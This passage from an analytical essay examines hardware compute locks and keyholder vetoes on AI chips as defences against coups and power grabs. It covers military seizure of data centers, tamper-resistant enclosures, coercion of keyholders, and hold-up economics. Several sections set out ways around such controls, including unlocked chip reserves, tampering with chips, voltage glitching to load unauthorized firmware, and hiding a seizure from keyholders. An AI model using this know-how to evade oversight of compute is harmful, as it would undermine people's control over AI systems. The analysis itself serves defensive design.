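Worse, rivals often share a government customer. The military can now use three competing models through one system (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its competitors took over the work. Michael said about 90% of classified use had moved off Anthropic by September 10, 2026 (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Qwest's refusal had the same weakness, since other companies could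 do what it refused to do.

Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on one model. Forethought likewise wants armed forces to buy AI from several providers, so that one company with a secret loyalty can't control all of it. That is sensible, but it makes one supplier's refusal matter less. A rival's compute key would help only if the job required the rival's signature even when the rival had no part in it.

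**Randomly chosen citizens** are harder to corrupt in advance because a plotter doesn't know who they will be, but they offer hardly any protection against a popular plot. Suppose a license needs approval from 15 members of a 25-member panel, and that a leader's loyal supporters will sign anything while everyone else refuses. If 35% of the public are loyal supporters, about 1% of panels would approve the license. That rises to about 21% of panels if half the public are loyal supporters, and to over 99% if 80% are, which is roughly the support that polls found for Fujimori's self-coup in Peru.

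Real panelists would also be less predictable than this. They would depend on experts to explain the request, and those experts might work for the firm or need a government clearance. A panel could sit for a week at a time and handle routine renewals quickly. But its members live in the host country, where the police can find them once their names leak, so each panel should probably serve briefly and anonymously.

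Some approval rules would let the host bypass all of these outsiders. If any one of several major states can issue a license, a host that is one of them can license its own power grab. Letting any one approver extend the life of old firmware, which Aarne and Petrie offer as the simplest way to prevent a deadlock, creates the same problem. They also suggest requiring a majority, which would stop the host from extending it alone.

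### How the host can get around an outside veto

A host government physically controls the data center, so it can try to bypass the lock. It has three ways to do this, and the veto delays a plot only as long as the quickest one takes.

The quickest way around the lock is to use chips it never covered. Barnett warns that states might refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centers, or stockpile chips before restrictions begin, or both. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of only a few chips can then run it. Assuming each copy needs eight chips, 10,000 unlocked military chips could run 1,250 copies of a stolen or secretly transferred model on the day the outsiders refused.

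Training a new model on a small unlocked reserve would take longer, but better methods keep reducing the compute required. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A reserve with 1% of the compute a frontier model needs today would be enough to train a model of the same ability after about four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate.

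The host could also remove the lock from chips it already has. Unlike a thief, it can bring in national laboratories and the engineers who built the data center, and no police will interrupt them. It might also order the chip company to sign new firmware. Aarne and Petrie point out that large-scale training would require tampering with many chips, but that breaking even one might be enough to take a powerful model outside the system. Removing the lock could take weeks or years, depending on how good the tamper protection is, and nobody has tested such protection against a major government.

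Rebuilding with new, unlocked chips is probably the slowest route. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and suggest that countries could deliberately keep it that way. A host would then need the allies it had just overruled to help build replacements. Even a country with every factory would need months to make and install the chips.

An outside veto may only delay a power grab, but six months could be long enough for an election or a court ruling, and might give reluctant officials a chance to resign. Other states could also respond if they noticed. This is a good reason to count every large store of unlocked chips before the lock comes into use, because a plotter who has already stockpiled them loses no time when the outsiders refuse.

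### Would a leading state accept an outside veto?

There are strong reasons to think it wouldn't. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that arrangements to preserve the balance of power ask leading states to give up or share a very large technological advantage. Such states would much rather keep their lead and promise not to threaten others. Some might also fear that a rival would secretly learn to bypass its own locks and then refuse to sign for everyone else's chips. The United States refused to give Britain and Canada a veto over nuclear strikes launched from their territory, so it seems unlikely to accept one over chips in Virginia. Outsiders could also demand something in return for their signatures.

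The argument that a state might accept it starts with fear of an uncontrolled race. In a simplified version of Aarne and Petrie's calculation, the present balance of power is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the first state to break an agreement has a 75% chance of winning, breaking it is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before counting the risk of catastrophe. Multiplying by the chance of avoiding catastrophe brings this below 1 if the risk is more than about 11%. Their fuller model puts the threshold at about 10%.

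This result depends heavily on how confident the leading state is of winning. If it thinks it has a 90% chance, it prefers the agreement only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 26%. Lagging states would therefore do better to negotiate early, while they still have military and economic leverage and the leader is unsure of winning.

The calculation also treats a state as having one set of interests. A president who plans to take power illegally at home has no reason to keep an agreement that makes this harder. Forethought argues that even very powerful leaders should want protection against AI-enabled coups if they don't know who will end up in a position to carry one out. This argument might persuade a president who expects an opponent to win the next election, but not once that president plans to cancel the election.

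A leading state might accept a weaker arrangement, which Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement. Other countries could use the chips to verify that the host was following agreed rules, but nobody abroad could switch the chips off. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be more stable than shared control, because if one side cheated, the others could respond immediately. If a firm and its government acted together, allies would have evidence but no veto, which is much less than a key but more than most judges on the secret court had in 2001.

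## When armed force takes the data center

An army can seize a data center by force without first persuading or replacing anyone. The keys then have to work while soldiers hold the building, the chips and probably some of the staff. Wiesner thought the available nuclear weapon locks couldn't fully stop a similar threat.

How much the keys help depends on what the soldiers want. They might want to run AI on the computers, take the weights of a model stored there, or keep anyone else from using the computers.

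### Running the chips, taking the model or wrecking the site

Remote keys help most against a force that wants to use the machines. Russian troops encountered a simple version in 2022, after they occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealership and moved some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya. But they couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely, according to Fylyppov and Lister in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Their account relies on one unnamed contact, but the German broadcaster DW reports that Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer, also said the machines had a remote lock.

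The owners didn't get their harvesters back. The contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants to work on the lock, and could still sell the machines for parts. According to DW, some American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around its repair restrictions, so a bypass may not have been hard to find.

Someone apparently locked the harvesters by sending them a command. The captors of a data center could block such a command by cutting the outside line, but an expiring license would still stop the chips.

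A remote key can't stop soldiers from carrying off a hard drive, and it doesn't protect the weights on the drive unless they are encrypted so that only particular chips can decrypt them. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor can also encrypt data leaving the sealed enclosure, so soldiers who tapped the cables between chips couldn't read it. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the enclosure must also keep intruders away from the chips' memory. If the captured site erases its copy of the weights, the owner loses little as long as it has another copy elsewhere.

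An attacker who only wants to deny others the compute may never enter the building. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a facility in Bahrain by landing nearby. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) points out that the guards, fences and cameras at these sites exist to keep out intruders, not missiles. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that further disruption in April took the whole Bahrain region offline. In September, Amazon acknowledged that it couldn't recover data stored only in that region, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had moved out by then. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran also claimed a later cruise-missile strike.

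A compute lock doesn't protect a data center against drones, and it could make it easier for an enemy to stop a country from using its chips. Chips that need renewed approval to keep running will also stop if someone cuts the cable that carries the approvals and keeps it cut. If approval requires three of five keyholders, an enemy who silenced three of their offices could shut down every locked data center in the country once the current licenses ran out, without attacking the data centers themselves.

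### The first week

Suppose soldiers seize a data center with 100,000 chips just after the keyholders have renewed its seven-day license.

At first, the chips keep running their existing jobs, because the license is valid whoever controls the building. The soldiers can start their own jobs as soon as they find someone who knows how, unless the hardware also checks what each job is.

The night staff have a brief chance to cut the power, which the remote keyholders can't do. The usage allowance in Petrie's design resets at power-on, so a technician who cut both main and backup power would wipe out a week of permission in seconds. For the same reason, it would be pointless to unplug the chips and truck them elsewhere, as the Russians did with the harvesters. An emergency power switch within reach of the staff could easily be more useful in the first hour than another keyholder abroad. An angry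 employee could misuse it, but if the keyholders could renew the license quickly, the site would probably lose hours of work rather than any chips.

By morning, the soldiers control the staff. They need engineers to schedule jobs and keep the cooling working, and they can force people to hand over passwords. The staff can't supply the remote keyholders' signatures, but the soldiers can make them help hide the seizure by answering the phone as usual and submitting next week's license request on the normal form.

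The keyholders therefore need some way to find out that the site has been seized. They would hear about an invasion on the news, but officers attempting a coup might seize the site quietly and control the broadcasters too. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that people can investigate any chip that goes silent. This should help to catch someone opening the chips, but not soldiers who used them without tampering with them.

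Location checks have a similar gap. Ansari describes a method that measures how quickly a chip responds to trusted servers, which might cost less than $1 million over several years. It would detect chips that had been moved to Chechnya, but not the capture of a data center whose chips stayed in place. A regular call with an agreed phrase, or a camera feed sent straight to the keyholders, seems more useful. Infrared imaging can also detect data centers by their heat, so an ally with satellites might be able to tell whether a site that had stopped communicating was still running.

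If the keyholders know about the seizure by the following Tuesday, they refuse to renew and the chips stop. Otherwise, they may sign the usual form and give the soldiers another week. Keyholders could guard against this by contacting the site before each renewal, through someone the soldiers are unlikely to control.

### What a valid license leaves for the captors

If the data center has 100,000 chips that each do 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, and uses 40% of that capacity, it does 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. The total available to the soldiers is that rate multiplied by the seconds left on the license.

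| Time left on the license | Operations available | Share of the largest known training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 0.7% |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | 5% |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 21% |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 62% |

The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, so companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

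Many strong models take much less compute to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement from Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, including the later stages of training. A commenter replies that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. At 10^26 operations per training run, a ninety-day license could cover about three runs, and a seven-day license about a quarter of one. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Even the seven-day total is more than twice that threshold.

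If the license limits operations instead of time, soldiers who seize the data center could run more operations in total. An allowance large enough for seven days at full speed would contain 6 × 10^25 operations, and soldiers who used only 40% of the capacity could make it last 17 days.

Larger data centers also make the same license riskier. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, that site could perform about 10^27 in a week, or twice the compute used to train Grok 4.

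Soldiers would probably spend their week running a model that was already there, because training one from scratch takes data, specialists and a lot of debugging. At eight chips per copy, the 100,000 chips could run at least 12,500 copies, probably starting on the first day.

Shortening the license to one day would cut the captors' total by six-sevenths, but an ordinary network failure could then stop the data center. Petrie suggests emergency ways to deliver approvals, such as sending them by satellite or carrying them to the site on a storage device. With these backups, sites near a border or in an unstable country could reasonably have shorter licenses than other sites.

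### What happens when engineers open the chips

An army's engineers have no reason to wait for the license to expire before they attack the lock. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways for the chip to erase its keys or disable itself before the engineers break it.

A fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls could detect cutting, which would change the mesh's electrical properties. Other sensors could watch for lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and rapid temperature changes, with a battery to keep them working if someone turned off the power. Capacitors could destroy the chip by sending a surge through it, or designers could fill the chip with tiny one-time switches that spoil its circuits when triggered. A more experimental option is to ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface.

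Another approach avoids the battery by deriving the secret key from the mesh, so that breaking the wall also destroys the key. But reading the mesh might take seconds, which is too slow for some attacks. And if the key only decrypts the chip's firmware, a single leaked unencrypted copy of that firmware could bring every captured chip back into use.

The best evidence that these defenses work comes from much smaller devices that protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their defenses, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. AI chips are also harder to enclose, because one chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat and the cooling air or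 liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall.

An attacker can sometimes make a circuit skip a security check by briefly disturbing its voltage. This is unreliable, and to defeat Petrie's off-switch it would have to work on thousands of separate circuits, which could also reset their allowances when they detected the disturbance. A firmware-only lock would be easier to defeat, because one well-timed disturbance during startup can make a chip accept unauthorized firmware.

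Petrie mainly had in mind a secret billion-dollar project outside any government. An army is a harder opponent, and he treats a state openly attacking chips in its possession as a more ambitious case. His main goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, not to protect every chip. Suppose an army has 20 teams that can each unlock one chip a day (an invented rate). It would need 500 days to unlock 10,000 chips but only one day to unlock eight, which might be enough to run one copy of a stolen model. So even a fairly good lock may prevent the army from running an AI workforce but not from using the model.

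### Signing at gunpoint

Soldiers could also force keyholders to sign. Petrie's analysis of threats to the signing system covers stolen keys, destroyed keys and broken network links, but not coercion. Designers should assume that a captured keyholder will cooperate, because relying on people to let soldiers hurt them or their families would be cruel and probably futile.

Spreading keyholders across different places gives more protection than asking them to be brave. Suppose, for illustration, that any three of five holders can approve a license. If all five work in one city and soldiers have a 20% chance of taking it, the soldiers have the same chance of capturing enough holders to approve a license. If the five work in different places and each has an independent 20% chance of being captured, the chance that soldiers capture at least three falls to about 6%. This benefit disappears if the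 holders all keep their keys with the same cloud company.

Holders could also have a duress code, a second PIN to enter when someone is forcing them to sign. It seems safer for the code to produce a valid signature, because a captor could try the resulting license on a chip within seconds and punish the holder if it failed. The code would also silently alert the other holders, who would then stop signing. This works only if the captor still needs another signature and the warning can get out of the building.

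Keyholders abroad are harder to capture, but they need to be reachable when the country has a legitimate emergency. They also need backups of their keys. Amazon permanently lost the data stored only in its Bahrain region, and a keyholder who kept the only copy of a signing key there would have lost it too. Petrie's advice to store encrypted backups in several places was meant for deliberate attacks on the keys, but it would help just as much if a drone strike on another target destroyed one of the copies.

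### When the alarm is wrong

A lock that destroys chips could do more damage than the attackers. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare but don't say how rare. If each sensor wrongly destroyed its chip once in 1,000 years on average, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a year, which an owner could probably tolerate. A fault that affected all the sensors at once would be far worse.

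A fire or cooling failure, for example, might set off thousands of sensors at once if they react to sudden temperature changes. The drone strikes on Amazon's sites damaged buildings, interrupted power and led to firefighting that caused water damage. Similar conditions could make chips destroy themselves, adding to the damage the attacker caused. Designers should probably have chips erase their keys when they detect heat or a loss of power, since an owner with backups can recover from that, and destroy themselves only on stronger evidence, such as a cut through the mesh.

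Keyholders can raise false alarms too. Suppose a data center loses contact with them once a year for ordinary reasons and soldiers seize it once a century. A keyholder who treated every lost connection as a seizure would be wrong about 99% of the time. A seven-day license gives keyholders several days to send someone to check, but if soldiers have seized the data center, they can use the chips during that time.

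### Domestic troops, host states and invaders

Soldiers can coerce only the keyholders they can get to, and that depends on whose soldiers they are.

| Who takes the data center | Keyholders within reach | Keyholders probably out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic troops during a coup | Company officers, regulators, judges and legislators | Allied governments and international staff abroad |
| A host state seizing foreign-owned machines | Local staff, local business partners and the host's own agencies and courts | The owner's head office and home government |
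| An invading army | Anyone left in occupied territory | Allies and officials who escaped |

The most valuable building for domestic troops to seize may be the office of a chip company that can sign firmware by itself. Requiring a firmware signature from abroad would protect against this better than adding another judge in the capital.

A host state that wants foreign-owned machines may not need soldiers. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus that uses American chips and has American partners. The project is led by G42, a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, who is also the president's brother. A host in a similar position could start a seizure by telling its own company to shut out the foreign partners, though nothing suggests that the UAE plans to do this.

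Keys held in the United States would work fairly well against such a seizure, because the host couldn't arrest the signers. But if UAE institutions came to depend on the site, refusing a license would also cut off people who had nothing to do with the seizure. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, said the first phase alone would have enough capacity to connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

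Protecting a site from missiles can make a seizure harder to detect. According to The Straits Times, after the Iranian strikes and a video in which Iran's armed forces threatened the campus, officials considered spreading it across the country and putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. This should make the compute harder to destroy, but keyholders abroad would have more sites to watch and would struggle to check what was running inside a mountain.

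An invading army might control the site for years, so the machines must stay unusable for longer than one license period. The best-known plan of this kind is for chip factories in Taiwan. In May 2024, Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported that the Dutch company ASML had reassured officials that it could shut down its most advanced machines there if China invaded. The report relied on anonymous sources, the companies declined to comment, and no invasion has tested the plan.

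The machines' need for maintenance may be at least as strong a safeguard as the remote shutoff. They quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, according to TechCentral's longer version of the Bloomberg story. An invader who blocked the shutoff command would still need the supplier's help, much as someone who captured locked chips would still need new licenses. AI chips need parts less often, so a supplier's refusal to service them would take much longer to have an effect.

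Mark Liu, then chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, told CNN that "Nobody can control TSMC by force", because an invasion would leave its factory inoperable. A public warning like this might deter an invader who wants the factory's output. It would not deter one who mainly wants to keep that output from everyone else and might be glad to see the machines switched off.

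## Keyholders who use their veto to extract concessions

A keyholder who can stop a data center that others depend on can also demand concessions in return for letting it run. Economists call this hold-up. For example, a cloud company might want a bigger contract, and an allied state might want cheaper access to the models.

### Why a signature gains value once the chips are installed

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up with the example of a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay the owner of a press $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment in it works out at another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. But once the press is installed, the only other publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. The first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its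 offer to just over $3,500, and the owner will probably accept. Without a second publisher, the owner would accept anything above $2,500, which covers the running costs and the $1,000 a day the press could earn elsewhere.

The press owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper can't miss editions while it waits for a court, so a threat to remove the press works even if it's illegal. The paper points out that newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally don't, because books are less urgent and a printer anywhere in the country can produce them. An AI company with a compute lock is more like a newspaper. It loses money every day its chips stand idle, and it can't get a veto holder's signature from anyone else.

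The economist Oliver Williamson, whom Klein and colleagues cite, called this "ex post small numbers opportunism" in 1975. Each side can choose among many partners before a deal but depends on one afterward.

The usual remedies for hold-up are common ownership and long-term contracts. Common ownership would give the AI company all the keys to its own chips, which would end the hold-up but make the lock useless. A contract could let keyholders refuse to sign only for specified reasons, but they may need to refuse for a reason nobody thought of. Designers therefore can't remove hold-up completely without removing the discretion that makes a keyholder useful.

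Hold-up can also prevent investments that would benefit everyone. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives the example of a chef who can spend 100 learning to cook for a tycoon on a yacht, where the meals will be worth 240 to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. An equal three-way split would give the chef 80, so the chef doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, because skippers are easy to replace. The chef then gets 120, which covers the 100 spent on learning.

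Suppose an AI company can build a data center for 100 that will earn 240. If it splits the earnings equally with one outside veto holder, it gets 120 and builds the data center. With two outside veto holders, it gets only 80, so it doesn't build. Hart and Moore conclude that no more than one party should have a veto over an asset, but a compute lock may need several veto holders. Their proof assumes that people invest in their own skills, and they note that it may fail for investment in physical assets such as data centers. The example still holds if keyholders can bargain for a share of the earnings.

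Klein and colleagues expect people who fear hold-up to protect themselves by keeping standby equipment that would otherwise not be worth having. For an AI company or a government, the obvious standby equipment is a stock of unlocked chips. Keyholders who ask for too much could therefore encourage owners to build the reserve that a plotter would later use to get around the lock.

### Each renewal reopens the bargain

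Keyholders who approve a data center permanently can bargain only before they sign. If the license expires, they can bargain again at each renewal, which is 52 times a year with seven-day licenses. Short licenses limit what a plotter can do after a seizure, but they also give keyholders more opportunities to demand concessions.

More renewals let a keyholder choose when to demand concessions, though they needn't increase the total conceded, since each renewal covers less computing. Hart (2009), in *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, argues that a fixed-price contract works well in normal times because the parties have nothing to argue about, and that hold-up happens when the value or cost is unusually high or low. A keyholder might sign without complaint for two years and then demand a concession in the week before a war.

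Reputation restrains some keyholders more than others. An outside auditor who demanded favors might lose other clients, but a regulator wouldn't run that risk, because an AI company can't switch regulators.

### Why several vetoes can cost more than one

The standard model of complementary monopolies, which goes back to the economist Augustin Cournot in 1838, shows how separate demands add up. Suppose every computing job needs all n signatures, signing costs the keyholders nothing, and the values of possible jobs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of jobs worth running is then 1 minus the total price of the signatures.

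If one holder charges p and the others together charge R, that holder's income is p(1 − p − R), which is highest when p = (1 − R)/2. When all n holders set their prices this way, each charges 1/(n + 1), and the share of jobs that run is also 1/(n + 1).

| Veto holders | Price each charges | Total price | Share of jobs that run | Holders' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
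| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.14 |

Five holders stop five-sixths of the jobs and earn less in total than one holder would, because each ignores the income the others lose when a higher price drives a job away. If the five agreed on a total price of 1/2, each would earn 1/20 instead of 1/36, and half of the jobs would run. But designers choose independent keyholders because holders who are used to agreeing on terms are easier for a plotter to win over together.

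The model assumes that holders care only about income, set prices separately, and charge the same for every job. It doesn't fit a judge who would go to prison for selling a signature. It is more realistic for companies and states, which might ask for a trade concession or a share of the computing in return for signing.

The result also depends on every signature being necessary. If any three of five holders can approve, an owner can ignore the two who charge the most. Each holder then has a reason to undercut the others, and in this model the price falls to zero unless the holders collude.

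### How much bargaining power does each holder have?

The rule in the five-holder example is "one officer, and G, and either A or C". The two officers can replace each other, and so can the ally (A) and the court (C), but nobody can replace the executive agency (G). In the pricing model, G would therefore charge 1/2 and the others nothing. If A and C agreed to act together, there would be two effective veto holders, and the share of jobs that run would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

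The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, assigns the replaceable holders some power too. A holder's score is the share of all possible signing orders in which that holder's signature completes the approval. Five holders can sign in 120 orders. G completes the approval if an officer and either A or C have already signed, which happens in 16 of the 24 orders in which G signs third and in all 48 orders in which G signs fourth or last. G's share is therefore 64/120, or 8/15. The other four holders split the remaining 56 orders equally, so each has a share of 14/120, or 7/60.

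The index assumes that every order is equally likely, so it ignores friendships, threats and the fact that G and C belong to the same state. It also measures only relative power. It gives each of five holders 1/5 under any threshold rule, even though a single holder can block approval when all five must sign but not when any two signatures are enough.

Hart and Moore use the same idea of random orders to divide money. When we apply it to the data center that costs 100 and earns 240, we should count the AI company as one bargainer that includes its two officers. The company and G then get 5/12 each, and the ally and the court get 1/12 each. The company's share is 100, so it would only break even. That is worse for the company than facing one outside veto holder but better than facing two, because the ally and the court partly compete with each other.

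### How flexHEG's designers would handle a refusal

The appendix to Aarne and Petrie's report on international uses of flexHEG considers the same problem for major states, which would approve the rules that the chips enforce. All the approvers must sign each new version of the rules. Each version expires after a set time, and a chip without a current version locks. The period might be one month at first, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly, and later rise to three months.

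Without a safeguard, one state could therefore shut down the world's locked chips by refusing to agree on the next version. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could let approvers extract excessive concessions. They propose letting a majority of approvers extend the old version, so that a single holdout could block changes to the rules but couldn't shut down the chips.

This seems a good way to limit hold-up, but it makes the old rules hard to change. Under unanimity, the approving state least worried about a danger already decides how strict the rules can be. If that state also knows the others will keep extending the old rules, it loses little by refusing to change them.

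If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly renew the old ones for its own data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a majority and also keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to issue conflicting versions. With only three approvers, however, a majority requirement lets any two withhold an extension to make demands of the third.

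States could instead share n votes, with k needed to pass a rule. According to the appendix, each major state would probably insist on enough votes to block a rule alone, so that the others can't pass one that slows down only its own chips. (The appendix gives that number as n − k, but blocking a rule takes n − k + 1.) A ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, would protect owners against harsh new demands, but it would also prevent anyone from forcing owners to install a fix for a flaw in the original rules.

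The appendix also offers protection through the baseline ruleset of uses that nobody can revoke, which it compares to a bill of rights. The ruleset limits hold-up in the same way as the second publisher in the printing-press example, by giving the owner something to fall back on. If the data center that earns 240 could still earn 150 from baseline uses, a veto holder could bargain over only 90. With an equal split, the concession would fall from 120 to 45.

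A generous baseline could make extensions unnecessary and make states more willing to accept a rule that doesn't give each of them a veto. But Aarne and Petrie think such a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions.

### Concessions won in the European Union and at the United Nations

The EU's sanctions on Russia work much like an expiring license that needs unanimous renewal. As of early 2025, the economic sanctions came up for renewal every January and July, and the list of sanctioned people and companies every March and September. RFE/RL's *EU Sanctions Deadlock?* reports that Hungary used almost every renewal of that list to try to get names removed, a process diplomats called the "EU sanctions dance".

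In January 2025, Hungary threatened to veto the economic sanctions because it wanted Russian gas to flow through Ukraine again. It didn't get that, but it got written assurances, including that the European Commission would discuss energy supplies with the countries involved.

The list came up next, with a deadline of March 15. Eunews (2025) reports that Hungary demanded the removal of nine names. On March 14, at the ambassadors' last possible meeting before the deadline, Hungary accepted the removal of four living people and three dead ones. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that the four living people were the businessmen Vladimir Rashevsky and Vyacheslav Kantor, Russia's sports minister, and a sister of the billionaire Alisher Usmanov.

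Hungary probably gained less from its threat than the seven removals suggest. The EU had already offered on March 7 to remove Rashevsky and the three dead people, and Reuters' sources attributed Rashevsky's removal to a weak legal case. By holding out for another week, Hungary therefore seems to have gained three more removals from a list of more than 2,400 names. It may have settled for so little because it needed the other members' goodwill on many other matters. A compute keyholder with fewer ties to the other parties might demand more.

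The other EU members have tried to reduce the number of renewals. On December 12, 2025, they used an emergency article of the EU treaty to freeze the Russian central bank's assets by qualified majority, so the freeze no longer needed unanimous approval every six months. Kreilinger (2025) warned in *Article 122 TFEU* that this could provoke vetoes elsewhere.

Two months later, Hungary vetoed a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. It had endorsed the loan in December in exchange for not having to help pay for it, according to Liboreiro (2026), in *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*. Hungary said it vetoed the loan because Russian oil deliveries through Ukraine had been interrupted, so the veto may not have been retaliation for the freeze. Ukrainska Pravda's *Revealed* (2026) explains that Hungary blocked the loan by refusing to vote for one of the three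 regulations the loan required. IEP Bocconi's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* had interpreted the December deal as Hungary giving up its veto. But Hungary's promise to cooperate gave little protection because a later step still needed its vote.

Hungary lifted the veto in April 2026, after Ukraine repaired the pipeline and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán lost an election. It is hard to say whether Ukraine made the repair because of the veto. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, thinks Ukraine's main aim was to build better relations with Orbán's successor.

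Veto holders also fight over how often they get to vote. In June 2026, EU leaders agreed to extend sanctions for twelve months instead of six, which ta3's *Lídri EÚ predĺžili sankcie proti Rusku o ďalších dvanásť mesiacov* (2026) describes as leaving less room for vetoes. But in September, Slovakia blocked the same change for the list of sanctioned individuals, as Novinky's *Slovensko zablokovalo návrh na prodloužení platnosti individuálních sankcí EU proti Rusku* reports. Slovakia then refused to renew the list unless the EU removed Usmanov and another Russian billionaire, according to Kenyon's *Slovakia Blocks EU Russia Sanctions Rollover* (2026). On September 14, ambassadors extended the list by one week to keep negotiating.

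The EU kept finding a compromise before its deadlines, but the UN Security Council failed to do so when renewing permission for aid deliveries to Syria. In 2014, the Council let UN agencies use four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. Russia and China vetoed a renewal in December 2019, and three weeks later the Council kept only two crossings, for six months instead of a year. In July 2020, it cut them to one. Russia vetoed another renewal in July 2023 and the permission lapsed, so the UN needed the Syrian government's consent again. A compute keyholder could similarly use successive renewals to narrow what a license allows.

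### Is leverage for weaker parties a benefit?

Aarne and Petrie suggest that designers might welcome the veto. They argue that if frontier AI could affect everyone's survival, it may be right to require the consent of all major stakeholders. States that lag behind in AI could use a veto to make the leaders slow down or share the technology. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use it regularly, because the threat would get the leaders to negotiate.

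This argument is strong because refusing a job leaves powerful AI in the same few hands, while offering to sign in return for wider access might spread it. A state that is behind in AI might also join an agreement only if it got this leverage.

However, keyholders may not use the leverage a veto gives them to help the people who need it most. Hungary and Slovakia used their vetoes partly to try to help Russian billionaires. A country with no key gains nothing unless a keyholder chooses to bargain for it. It would probably be better to write the weaker parties' share into the original agreement, for example as a guaranteed amount of computing, and reserve the veto for dangerous jobs.

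Aarne and Petrie also suggest limiting the veto to chips used for AI research. Other chips would run existing AI systems under the baseline ruleset. A dispute between states would then delay the next model but leave hospitals and payment systems running. This would greatly reduce the harm from hold-up, if the hardware could reliably distinguish research from ordinary use.

### When hold-up becomes a power grab

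A keyholder whose compute key can only stop chips can still influence how they are used through hold-up, which means withholding approval to extract a concession. Suppose a president who controls G offers to sign an AI company's licenses if its next model puts the president's orders first. The company agrees because its chips are idle, and the president gains a loyal AI system by using the power to refuse. The other keyholders may approve the training run because they don't know about the bargain.

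The kind of concession a keyholder demands matters more than its size. A keyholder who demands money is corrupt, but the lock still works afterward. If the holder demands a second key, the removal of another holder or an exemption for its own chips, each concession makes its next demand harder to refuse. At that point, it would make sense to treat the hold-up as an attempt to seize power.

A holder can also refuse selectively. A government that signed promptly for friendly companies but slowly for a newspaper's cloud provider could weaken its critics without shutting down the whole system. Designers can make this harder by issuing one license for a large batch of chips, so that a holder must approve or refuse all of them. Aarne and Petrie note a similar advantage in location locks, where the operator of the servers can choose which places are allowed but can't single out particular devices.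 A law could also make it a crime to ask for anything in return for a signature, although a president who controlled the prosecutors would have little to fear.

The most dangerous keyholder is one that doesn't depend on locked chips. A state that does depend on them usually loses something when it refuses to renew everyone's approval. Aarne and Petrie warn about a state that secretly unlocks its own chips and then refuses to approve anyone else's. If it had 30% of the world's AI chips and all the rest were locked, it would have 100% of the working ones once the current approvals expired, and could then demand almost anything. A firmware flaw might let a state unlock very many chips at once.

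Letting a majority extend the old rules would keep the other states' chips running. But those states would still be obeying rules that the freed state ignored, and the freed state could veto any change that loosened them. The other approvers might therefore need the power to change the rules together without that state's signature, but they could also misuse this power against a state that had done nothing wrong.

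## Comparing whole sets of keyholders across all the grabs

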